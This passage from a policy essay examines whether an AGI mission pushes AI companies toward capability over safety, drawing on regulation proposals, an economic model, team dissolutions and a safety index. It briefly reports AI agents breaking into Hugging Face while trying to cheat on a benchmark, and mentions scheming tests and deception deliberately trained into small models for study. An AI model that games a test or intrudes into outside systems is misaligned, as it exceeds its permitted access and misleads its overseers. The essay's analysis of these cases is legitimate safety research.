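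Constraints also have drawbacks. The same limit would rule out a plan worth 1,000 because its risk was 2.1%, which seems perverse, and somebody has to defend choosing 2% over 1% or 3%. A limit of 0.5% would rule out both plans, which would be awkward for an organisation whose purpose is AGI, because restraint doesn't count as success under its mission. It would suit those who, like Klotz, think that anyone who wants to create general intelligence has a duty of caution because we are uncertain about its value.

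A constraint also depends on honest measurement. If the company estimates the risk of plan A at 1.9% instead of 5%, the plan passes. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe with any precision, so a limit means little if the company that wants to go ahead also makes the estimate. Even a company that ranks safety above everything else therefore faces the complaint about authority.

### What the companies have asked for

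OpenAI's main evidence that it took governance seriously early on is *Governance of superintelligence*, which it published in May 2023, about six months after it released ChatGPT. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.

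They expected the world to need such an authority "eventually". Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The essay described the risks of 2023's systems as similar to those of other internet technologies.

The essay also argues that OpenAI should build this technology because superintelligence would lead to a much better world, and because stopping it would be difficult and risky. The cost of building it falls every year, more people are trying, and preventing them might take "something like a global surveillance regime". This second reason fits awkwardly with the proposal, because an authority that had to find every project above a threshold would need a lot of surveillance too. A ban would probably be harder to enforce, since developers who can get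 permission have less reason to hide, but both schemes would need much of the same monitoring and enforcement.

The companies' enthusiasm for rules has varied. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies they needed to keep growing and beat China. OpenAI changed direction again on 9 September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Lehane called for national requirements based on a model's capabilities, with common tests, independent assessments and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. These would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

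Anthropic's calls became more demanding over the same year. In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks related to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan would give independent evaluators permanent access to each frontier company, have companies in democracies agree on common limits, and seek cooperation with authoritarian states where possible (summarised in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*).

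On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for legislation that would go beyond risk assessments and testing. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also wants auditors to have the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and slower frontier development. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Republic World reported that OpenAI's proposal for common standards included a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that this limit would rise as safety methods improved.

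### Does asking for rules answer the critique?

The complaint is about when binding rules take effect, so OpenAI's 2023 essay doesn't answer it by proposing an inspecting authority, even though the proposal came before anyone had built superintelligence. The IAEA also came second, since governments founded it in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons. More than three years after the essay, Lehane was still calling for compatible international standards.

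The companies can fairly reply that they don't write the laws, but they do control when they build. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled under a president who dismisses calls for regulation, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can wait, though it delayed to improve its own security, not to wait for Congress. The charge that governance comes second in time is therefore correct, but the companies share the blame with legislators.

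Their recent statements go further on what comes first. Lehane wrote that OpenAI should put "certain safety bars" first if it can't meet them without slowing the growth of capability. This treats safety as a constraint, as would a law that let the government block unsafe models, which Amodei supports. Lehane also gave a more instrumental reason for strong safeguards, calling them part of "the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". A company can sincerely hold both views, but only treating safety as a constraint gives it a reason to obey a rule that makes its products less popular.

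The companies' positions on specific rules that would burden them are better evidence than their general statements. Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had lobbied against, according to NDTV. He said the recent jump in capabilities had made OpenAI reconsider. That is a real change of position, but the bills would require fairly little of OpenAI as a frontier developer. They concern who may assess AI risks, who may audit AI systems, how companion chatbots must protect children, and how gene-synthesis companies must screen orders. As Lehane describes them, none would let a regulator stop OpenAI from training a more capable model.

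Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy organisation LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay but doesn't believe Anthropic will work for them. In posts reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. According to the article, that bill would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. That would be a good test of whether governance is second in rank, because Anthropic would have to support an actual limit on its own work. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so there should soon be evidence either way.

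Critics also disagree about whether the proposed rules would constrain anyone much. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House worry instead that the companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposed exemption for startups and small developers partly addresses that concern. Both complaints could be true of the same law if it burdened newcomers who reached the frontier without slowing the companies already there.

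The calls for rules come closest to answering the complaint about authority, because independent testing and letting the government block models would take some decisions away from the builders. Amodei agrees with Karpf that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that approving individual models would transfer much real control. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

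Even a capable regulator would have authority only over how companies build AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, and admitted that they didn't know how to design a way to do this. But they presented the decision to build as already made. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the question has always been how to build AI as well as whether to, since careful choices can make the risks much smaller. He is right that the size of the risk isn't fixed, but he rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and adds that "if we [Anthropic] ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Common Dreams). His proposals would let outsiders slow the company down or block a particular model, but the company would still decide whether the whole project was worth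 continuing.

Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement also affects other companies. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices put pressure on rivals to adopt them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. He believes even the best current practices are far from adequate. If so, spreading them would not make up for drawing more companies into the race to superintelligence.

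### Putting governance first

The best-known alternative would put governance first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Its signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

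A preamble notes that many leading AI companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade", and lists concerns that range from the loss of jobs and freedoms to human extinction. The organisers wanted to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist. Others include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the US military. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute's website later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

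*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a national poll that the institute also published. In it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because people can reject the status quo without opposing a race, and some respondents may have had no opinion. The 64% result is more relevant, although it comes from an organisation campaigning for that answer.

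In principle, the Statement answers all three complaints. Its conditions come before development, they hold however valuable superintelligence might be, and scientists and the public decide whether developers have met them. Most objections to it are about whether it could work in practice.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, while a body strong enough to stop everyone would have dangerous power of its own. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz, who signed it, reports several replies. The writer Scott Alexander defended agreeing on a goal before working out how to reach it. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined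 "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. Ball's argument is stronger than Tegmark's, because an inspector can see children in a factory but a company can train a model out of sight. However, his objection also counts against OpenAI's proposed inspectorate, and it doesn't show that building superintelligence as soon as possible is any safer.

Ball also objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Scientists may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and the Statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence they may go, who would certify a scientific consensus, or how much public support counts as "strong". One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions. Russell interprets the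 demand more modestly. He says it is a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction, not a ban "in the usual sense".

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that the institute's campaigns will slow innovation and let China catch up, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. This objection would apply to a ban in only one country, so Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, wants any American ban to come with agreements and deterrence to stop other countries too. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also argues that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, since extra time could help safety research, but he is right that a slower pace doesn't by itself give anyone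 the power to say no.

Legislators have begun to take up the idea. In September 2026, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The permanent ban goes further than the Statement, whose signatories would allow superintelligence once both conditions were met.

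In another respect, the Statement is less restrictive than the critique of AGI goals. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a company could still build AGI that merely matches people. The institute's press release sets a lower bar, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would bring the prohibition closer to AGI. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. In October 2025 he argued that if sceptics were right that superintelligence is distant, such a rule would barely affect AI development for the next few years. By September 2026 Lehane was reporting that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He called this "evidence of the direction of travel", though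 not yet AI improving itself without human help.

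## Does an AGI goal pull an organisation toward capability?

The critique of AGI goals depends on the prediction that people in an organisation devoted to AGI will put more and more of their effort into capability, even if they sincerely care about safety and governance. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, and the record of the past few years partly supports them. It is much harder to show that the goal, rather than market competition, is responsible.

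### How the pull could work

Capability is easier to measure than safety. Soon after training a model, a laboratory can test how well it solves mathematics problems or writes software, and compare the result with a rival's. A good safety team mostly prevents harm, and nobody can count the incidents that didn't happen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked at nine companies and found no public plan that put a number on the risk of losing control of an AI system. The companies' safety thresholds are rarely quantitative either, so a manager comparing requests for staff will often have test scores to support the capability team's request but only arguments to support the safety team's.

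A goal also affects who works for an organisation. People who think AGI would be wonderful are more likely to apply to a company that is building it, and those who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within the same week in February 2026, warning of risks. If enough of them leave, fewer people remain to argue for delay. But an AGI goal can also attract cautious people. OpenAI's promise of *beneficial* AGI drew some of the researchers who worried most about AGI, and Anthropic says it began as a safety research lab. Safety researchers who stay or join usually don't make the news, unlike those who resign.

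Pursuing AGI also creates commercial pressure. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit to avoid profit incentives, but they later set up a for-profit arm to pay for AGI, which they expected to cost billions of dollars. Investors who provide that much expect revenue, which requires products, and these need engineers, launch dates and a lot of computing power. Safety researchers then have to compete with paying customers for the same chips.

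Finally, a company that trades safety against benefits will accept more risk the more it expects AGI to achieve. In its published Risk Reports, Anthropic weighs benefits against risks and considers *marginal risk*, the danger its models add to the danger from everyone else's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says this comparison can play a major role in a decision to proceed. Weighing benefits is reasonable, and drug regulators do it too, but a company that expects enormous benefits and careless rivals will nearly always conclude that it should carry on.

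### Research on goals in organisations

Psychologists have argued for years about whether goals make people neglect everything else. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman warned that managers prescribe goals too freely. They argued that specific, difficult goals can narrow people's attention, encourage risk-taking and tempt people to cheat. In one experiment they describe, students corrected a paragraph with both grammar and content mistakes. Those told simply to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a specific goal for one kind.

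Their best-known example from business is the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and was on sale by 1970. Safety was not part of the goal, and in their account managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. The Pinto's fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and overlooking a very large body of research in which specific, difficult goals improved performance. They were right about the anecdotes. Many companies have sold dangerous cars without a slogan about weight and price, so the Pinto can't show what the goal contributed.

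Still, the two sides' evidence is easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. If a goal makes people much better at what it specifies, it isn't surprising that they sometimes do less of what it leaves out. The usual remedy is to set a goal for the neglected task too. This works for grammar and content because a supervisor can count both kinds of mistake, but it works less well for AI safety because nobody is sure what to count.

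This research also has limited relevance to missions. The experiments mostly gave individuals precise targets for a short task, while "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" is very imprecise. The findings apply better to the targets that laboratory staff work towards from week to week, such as a benchmark score or a release date, which a company could have whatever its mission was.

### A model of divided effort

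The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more exact account of what happens when only part of a job can be measured. They studied how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks. One example is the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A factory worker paid by the piece may likewise produce more at lower quality, or wear out the machines. Rewards therefore affect how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

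In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears the cost of that effort. The employer sees only imperfect signals of it and bases the worker's pay on them. A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this could affect an AI laboratory. Its staff divide their effort between capability, *c*, and governance, *v*, which here includes safety work. They receive a reward of 1 for each unit of capability effort and *g* for each unit of governance effort. Their total gain, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is

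c + g·v − ½(c² + v² + c·v)

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. The term c·v makes the tasks compete, since the more people do of one, the more it costs them to add some of the other. Staff keep adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

1 = c + ½v  
g = v + ½c

Solving these equations gives c = (4 − 2g)/3 and v = (4g − 2)/3. When g is 0.5 or less, the formula for v gives zero or a negative number. Effort can't be negative, so governance gets none and capability gets 1.

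| Reward for governance (g) | Capability effort (c) | Governance effort (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Nobody in this laboratory opposes governance. At *g* = 0.3, governance work is still rewarded, but capability already takes so much of their attention that even a little governance work would take 0.5 per unit off their payoff, more than the reward adds. At *g* = 0.8, governance earns 80% of the reward for capability but gets only half as much effort.

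An AGI goal could make this worse by raising the reward for capability. If that reward is *k* instead of 1, governance gets no effort until *g* exceeds half of *k*. With *g* unchanged at 0.8, raising *k* from 1 to 1.6 reduces governance effort from 0.4 to zero. But strong demand for a chatbot would also raise *k*. And a mission to make AGI benefit everyone could raise *g*, if managers took the "benefit everyone" part seriously when deciding promotions and budgets.

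The result also depends on the assumption that the two tasks compete. Defenders of frontier laboratories often say the tasks don't compete, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. If the sign in front of c·v changes from plus to minus, work on one task makes the other easier. Governance effort is then 0.67 even when nobody rewards it, and capability effort is 1.33.

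Both assumptions are probably right about some kinds of work. Reducing a model's false statements improves the product, while delaying a launch until an outside team has finished its tests, or letting an auditor block it, mostly slows the product down. So if there is a pull toward capability, it should least affect safety work that improves products and most affect work that delays them or hands decisions to outsiders.

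Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it, and that sometimes a fixed wage is best. Employers can also use rules in place of rewards, or give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For an AI company, dividing the work this way would mean a separate safety team with resources that nobody else could take, which is close to what OpenAI promised in 2023.

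### Superalignment and the teams that followed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

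The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and doubled that every year, reserving 20 units for four years would give the team 80 unit-years out of 1,500, or about 5%. Even so, safety teams rarely get a promise that specific and public.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike explained in public posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for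 chips. The pledge covered four years, so a slow start didn't strictly break it, but OpenAI dissolved the team before it could receive the rest.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and Brockman defended OpenAI's record, including its early calls for international governance of AGI. The company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research.

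There is a reasonable case for having safety researchers work alongside the people training a model, because they can then change it, whereas a separate team may write papers that nobody acts on. Under the multitask model, though, people responsible for both an AI model's performance and its safety are likely to neglect safety if managers can measure only performance.

Leike's account is good evidence that safety work lost out at OpenAI, since he ran the team and resigned over it. It is weaker evidence against the AGI goal. He blamed the priority given to products, said OpenAI should become a "safety-first AGI company", and soon joined Anthropic to continue similar research. He evidently thought a company could aim for AGI and have better priorities than OpenAI's.

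In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a related complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking up. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, which suggests they feared reprisals. Like Leike, they blamed financial incentives more than the goal of AGI.

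Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the nine companies that had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute's reviewers credited both for this, but found that OpenAI's treatment of people who raise concerns did not match its policy.

OpenAI went on to close other teams. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission. In February 2026 Platformer reported that the company had disbanded this team too and moved its handful of members to other jobs. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

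Young companies reorganise constantly, so the apparent pattern of three closures in 21 months would mean more if OpenAI's product and capability teams had lasted longer, which is hard to establish from outside. Closing a team also doesn't necessarily end its work. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had several groups working mainly on technical safety, including groups that study models' internal workings, test for dangerous capabilities and look for signs of scheming, where a model appears cooperative while pursuing other aims.

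### How much effort goes into safety?

Tracking the share of staff, money or computing power that each company devotes to safety would be a better test than counting closed teams, but the companies publish little of this. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" on a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without saying how large they were. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group, and people he didn't count may have taken over the work.

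Most spending figures cover grants to outsiders, so they don't show how AI companies divide their own budgets. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Google DeepMind fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation promised in March to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" and health among its main areas.

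Published research is easier to count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of companies' technical papers relevant to extreme risks, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
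| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI published 12 safety papers in 2024, its highest annual count, even though it dissolved its Superalignment team that year. The count fell by a quarter in 2025, but if OpenAI keeps up its pace from early 2026, it will reach 12 again. Judging by these counts, OpenAI doesn't seem to be abandoning safety research. But papers take months to appear, so some of the 2024 papers probably came from people who had already left.

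The larger problem is that these are totals, not shares. If a company publishes nine safety papers a year while its research staff triples, safety has become a much smaller part of what it does. The list also counts short and major papers equally, omits unpublished work, and had two different compilers. It shows that four companies had no qualifying papers, but not whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has shifted its effort towards capability.

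### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to assess more broadly what companies do about safety. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators, from the quality of tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, each expert covering the areas they knew best. They graded companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. The 2025 scores in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

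| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
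| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F | F |

The top three scores hardly changed. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because it lost 0.03 points, which means little when the panel has gained a member and the institute has added two indicators. Scores for xAI and DeepSeek fell much more.

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed people. Reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. OpenAI disputes this. It told the institute that it has a public plan and pointed to an article about its approach to safety and alignment.

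The details fit the expectation that companies neglect safety work that slows them down or gives outsiders power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade, or tied for it, in information sharing. But none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a *human uplift trial*, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Its executives can also overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

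This is only a correlation between the kind of safety work and how much of it gets done. A company that cared only about profit would also do less of the slow, expensive testing.

The index has weaknesses as a measure of safety, too. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company could look careless. The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. Companies that disclose more may also be safer, but some of the gap may reflect how much information the reviewers had. Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and change. Its objection is fair for the indicator on preventing users from removing safeguards, which is very hard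 to satisfy with open models, but openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

The index has a more basic problem as evidence about AGI goals. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence for now, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. If reviewers mark companies down partly for pursuing superintelligence, low marks can't be independent evidence that pursuing it makes companies less safe. One indicator can't account for grades this low, but the reviewers' views on superintelligence may have influenced how they judged the others.

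### The AGI goal or the market?

The index doesn't allow a proper comparison between companies with an AGI goal and companies without one, because the Future of Life Institute describes all nine as aiming for AGI or superintelligence. The companies do differ in their stated missions. OpenAI names AGI in its mission and scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which doesn't. Anthropic doesn't either, and it scored highest. The three companies with the best grades all have missions about benefiting humanity, but they also have years of safety research behind them and more money than most of the others. With nine companies and this many differences between them, the ranking provides almost no evidence about the effect of a mission.

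DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F, although they differ in their goals and the commercial pressure they face. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as its aim and said he was in no hurry to make money. The index included DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. Of the nine companies, it is the nearest to having a strong AGI goal and weak commercial pressure. Mistral is closer to the reverse. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI, and the company sells its models and services to businesses. The comparison is rough, because neither company answered the survey and Chinese rules give DeepSeek fewer reasons to publish voluntary commitments. But it suggests that a company can neglect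 safety whether or not it believes in AGI.

Many people close to the industry put more weight on competition than on the goal of AGI. Even Max Tegmark, who leads the campaign to prohibit superintelligence, said in an interview carried by Magzter that AI companies race each other to the bottom because they are "completely unregulated" and lack incentives to prioritise safety.

The companies' changing commitments support the same conclusion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Meta, for example, replaced an instruction to "Stop" at its highest risk level with "Develop with Mitigations". Some of the companies now make their safeguards depend on what their competitors do.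 The four have different missions and owners but face the same rivals, so competition is a likely common cause. Between 2024 and 2026 all four also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, which the pursuit of AGI alone would not obviously require.

The timing of events at OpenAI also supports the commercial explanation. The company had the same mission when it created its Superalignment team as when it dissolved the team, so the mission alone can't explain why priorities changed. But competition intensified between the two dates, as Google, Anthropic and others released stronger rivals to ChatGPT.

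The problem extends beyond AGI companies. Most organisations that use AI aren't trying to build AGI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing across the field, as more organisations adopt policies and more governments set up safety institutes, but isn't keeping pace with deployment.

However, the commercial explanation and the critique of AGI goals can both be right if the goal brought the company into the market. OpenAI took on investors to pay for developing AGI, and it then needed products to satisfy them. On that account, the goal created the commercial pressure that did the damage. A researcher who compared only companies under equal commercial pressure would miss this effect.

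Companies can face the same commercial pressure without needing outside capital. Meta and Google were huge commercial companies before they built frontier models, and they can fund AI research from their advertising revenue. If the need for outside capital were the main problem, they should have better safety records than OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't score better on the index. OpenAI's history shows how an AGI goal can lead a company into commercial pressure, but removing the goal from a company's mission wouldn't be enough to protect its safety work.

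The goal's influence should be easiest to see when it conflicts with profit. A company that builds AI only to make money could stop training frontier models if cheaper ones earned more, as many software companies do by building on other people's models. A company that exists to bring about AGI would find that much harder, because it would be giving up its purpose. As long as the most capable models also bring in the most customers, the company has both reasons to build them, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more.

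## Does safety research need a company that builds frontier models?

An AGI goal and commercial demand both give a company reasons to build ever more capable models. Anthropic gives another reason, arguing that researchers can't learn to make AI safe without working on the most capable systems. If that is right, people who fear AI have a reason to build it themselves, and safety research requires some capability work.

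### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic set out this position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It starts from a view about science in general, that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. For AI safety, that means training and testing real systems. Anthropic accepts that those systems could in principle be small, but gives four reasons why small ones won't do:

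1. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A weak model does neither well enough to test the method.
3. The aim is to make future models safe, so researchers must learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
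4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic admits that this creates "a difficult trade-off". Its research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It leaned towards caution at first, training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and using it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

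Anthropic still makes this argument. In a passage of its 2026 scaling policy quoted by PC Gamer, it warns that careful developers "would lose their ability to do safety research" if they held back while others went ahead.

Three premises lead from the four reasons to the conclusion that safety-minded people should run a frontier company:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Researchers can get enough access to those models only at a company that builds them.
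3. The safety gained outweighs the harm done by speeding up AI development.

The argument also assumes that somebody else, perhaps less careful, would build frontier models anyway. If nobody else would, the simplest way to avoid their dangers would be not to build them.

### Which research needs frontier models?

The events of 2026 support Anthropic's first reason. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Only a model that can hack can misbehave in this way, so nobody could have observed it a few years earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated, later admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand what AI agents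 are doing when many work together.

However, researchers can produce some dangers artificially. In *Core views*, Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into small models so that it could study them before they appeared in stronger ones. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. So Anthropic itself preferred small models for studying some of the most alarming behaviour. This method only works for traits that researchers have already thought of.

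The second reason has weakened with time. A frontier model from 2023 is weak by current standards, so a method that needed one of the largest models then may now run on a model that anyone can download. Such methods require a certain level of ability, which the frontier moves past.

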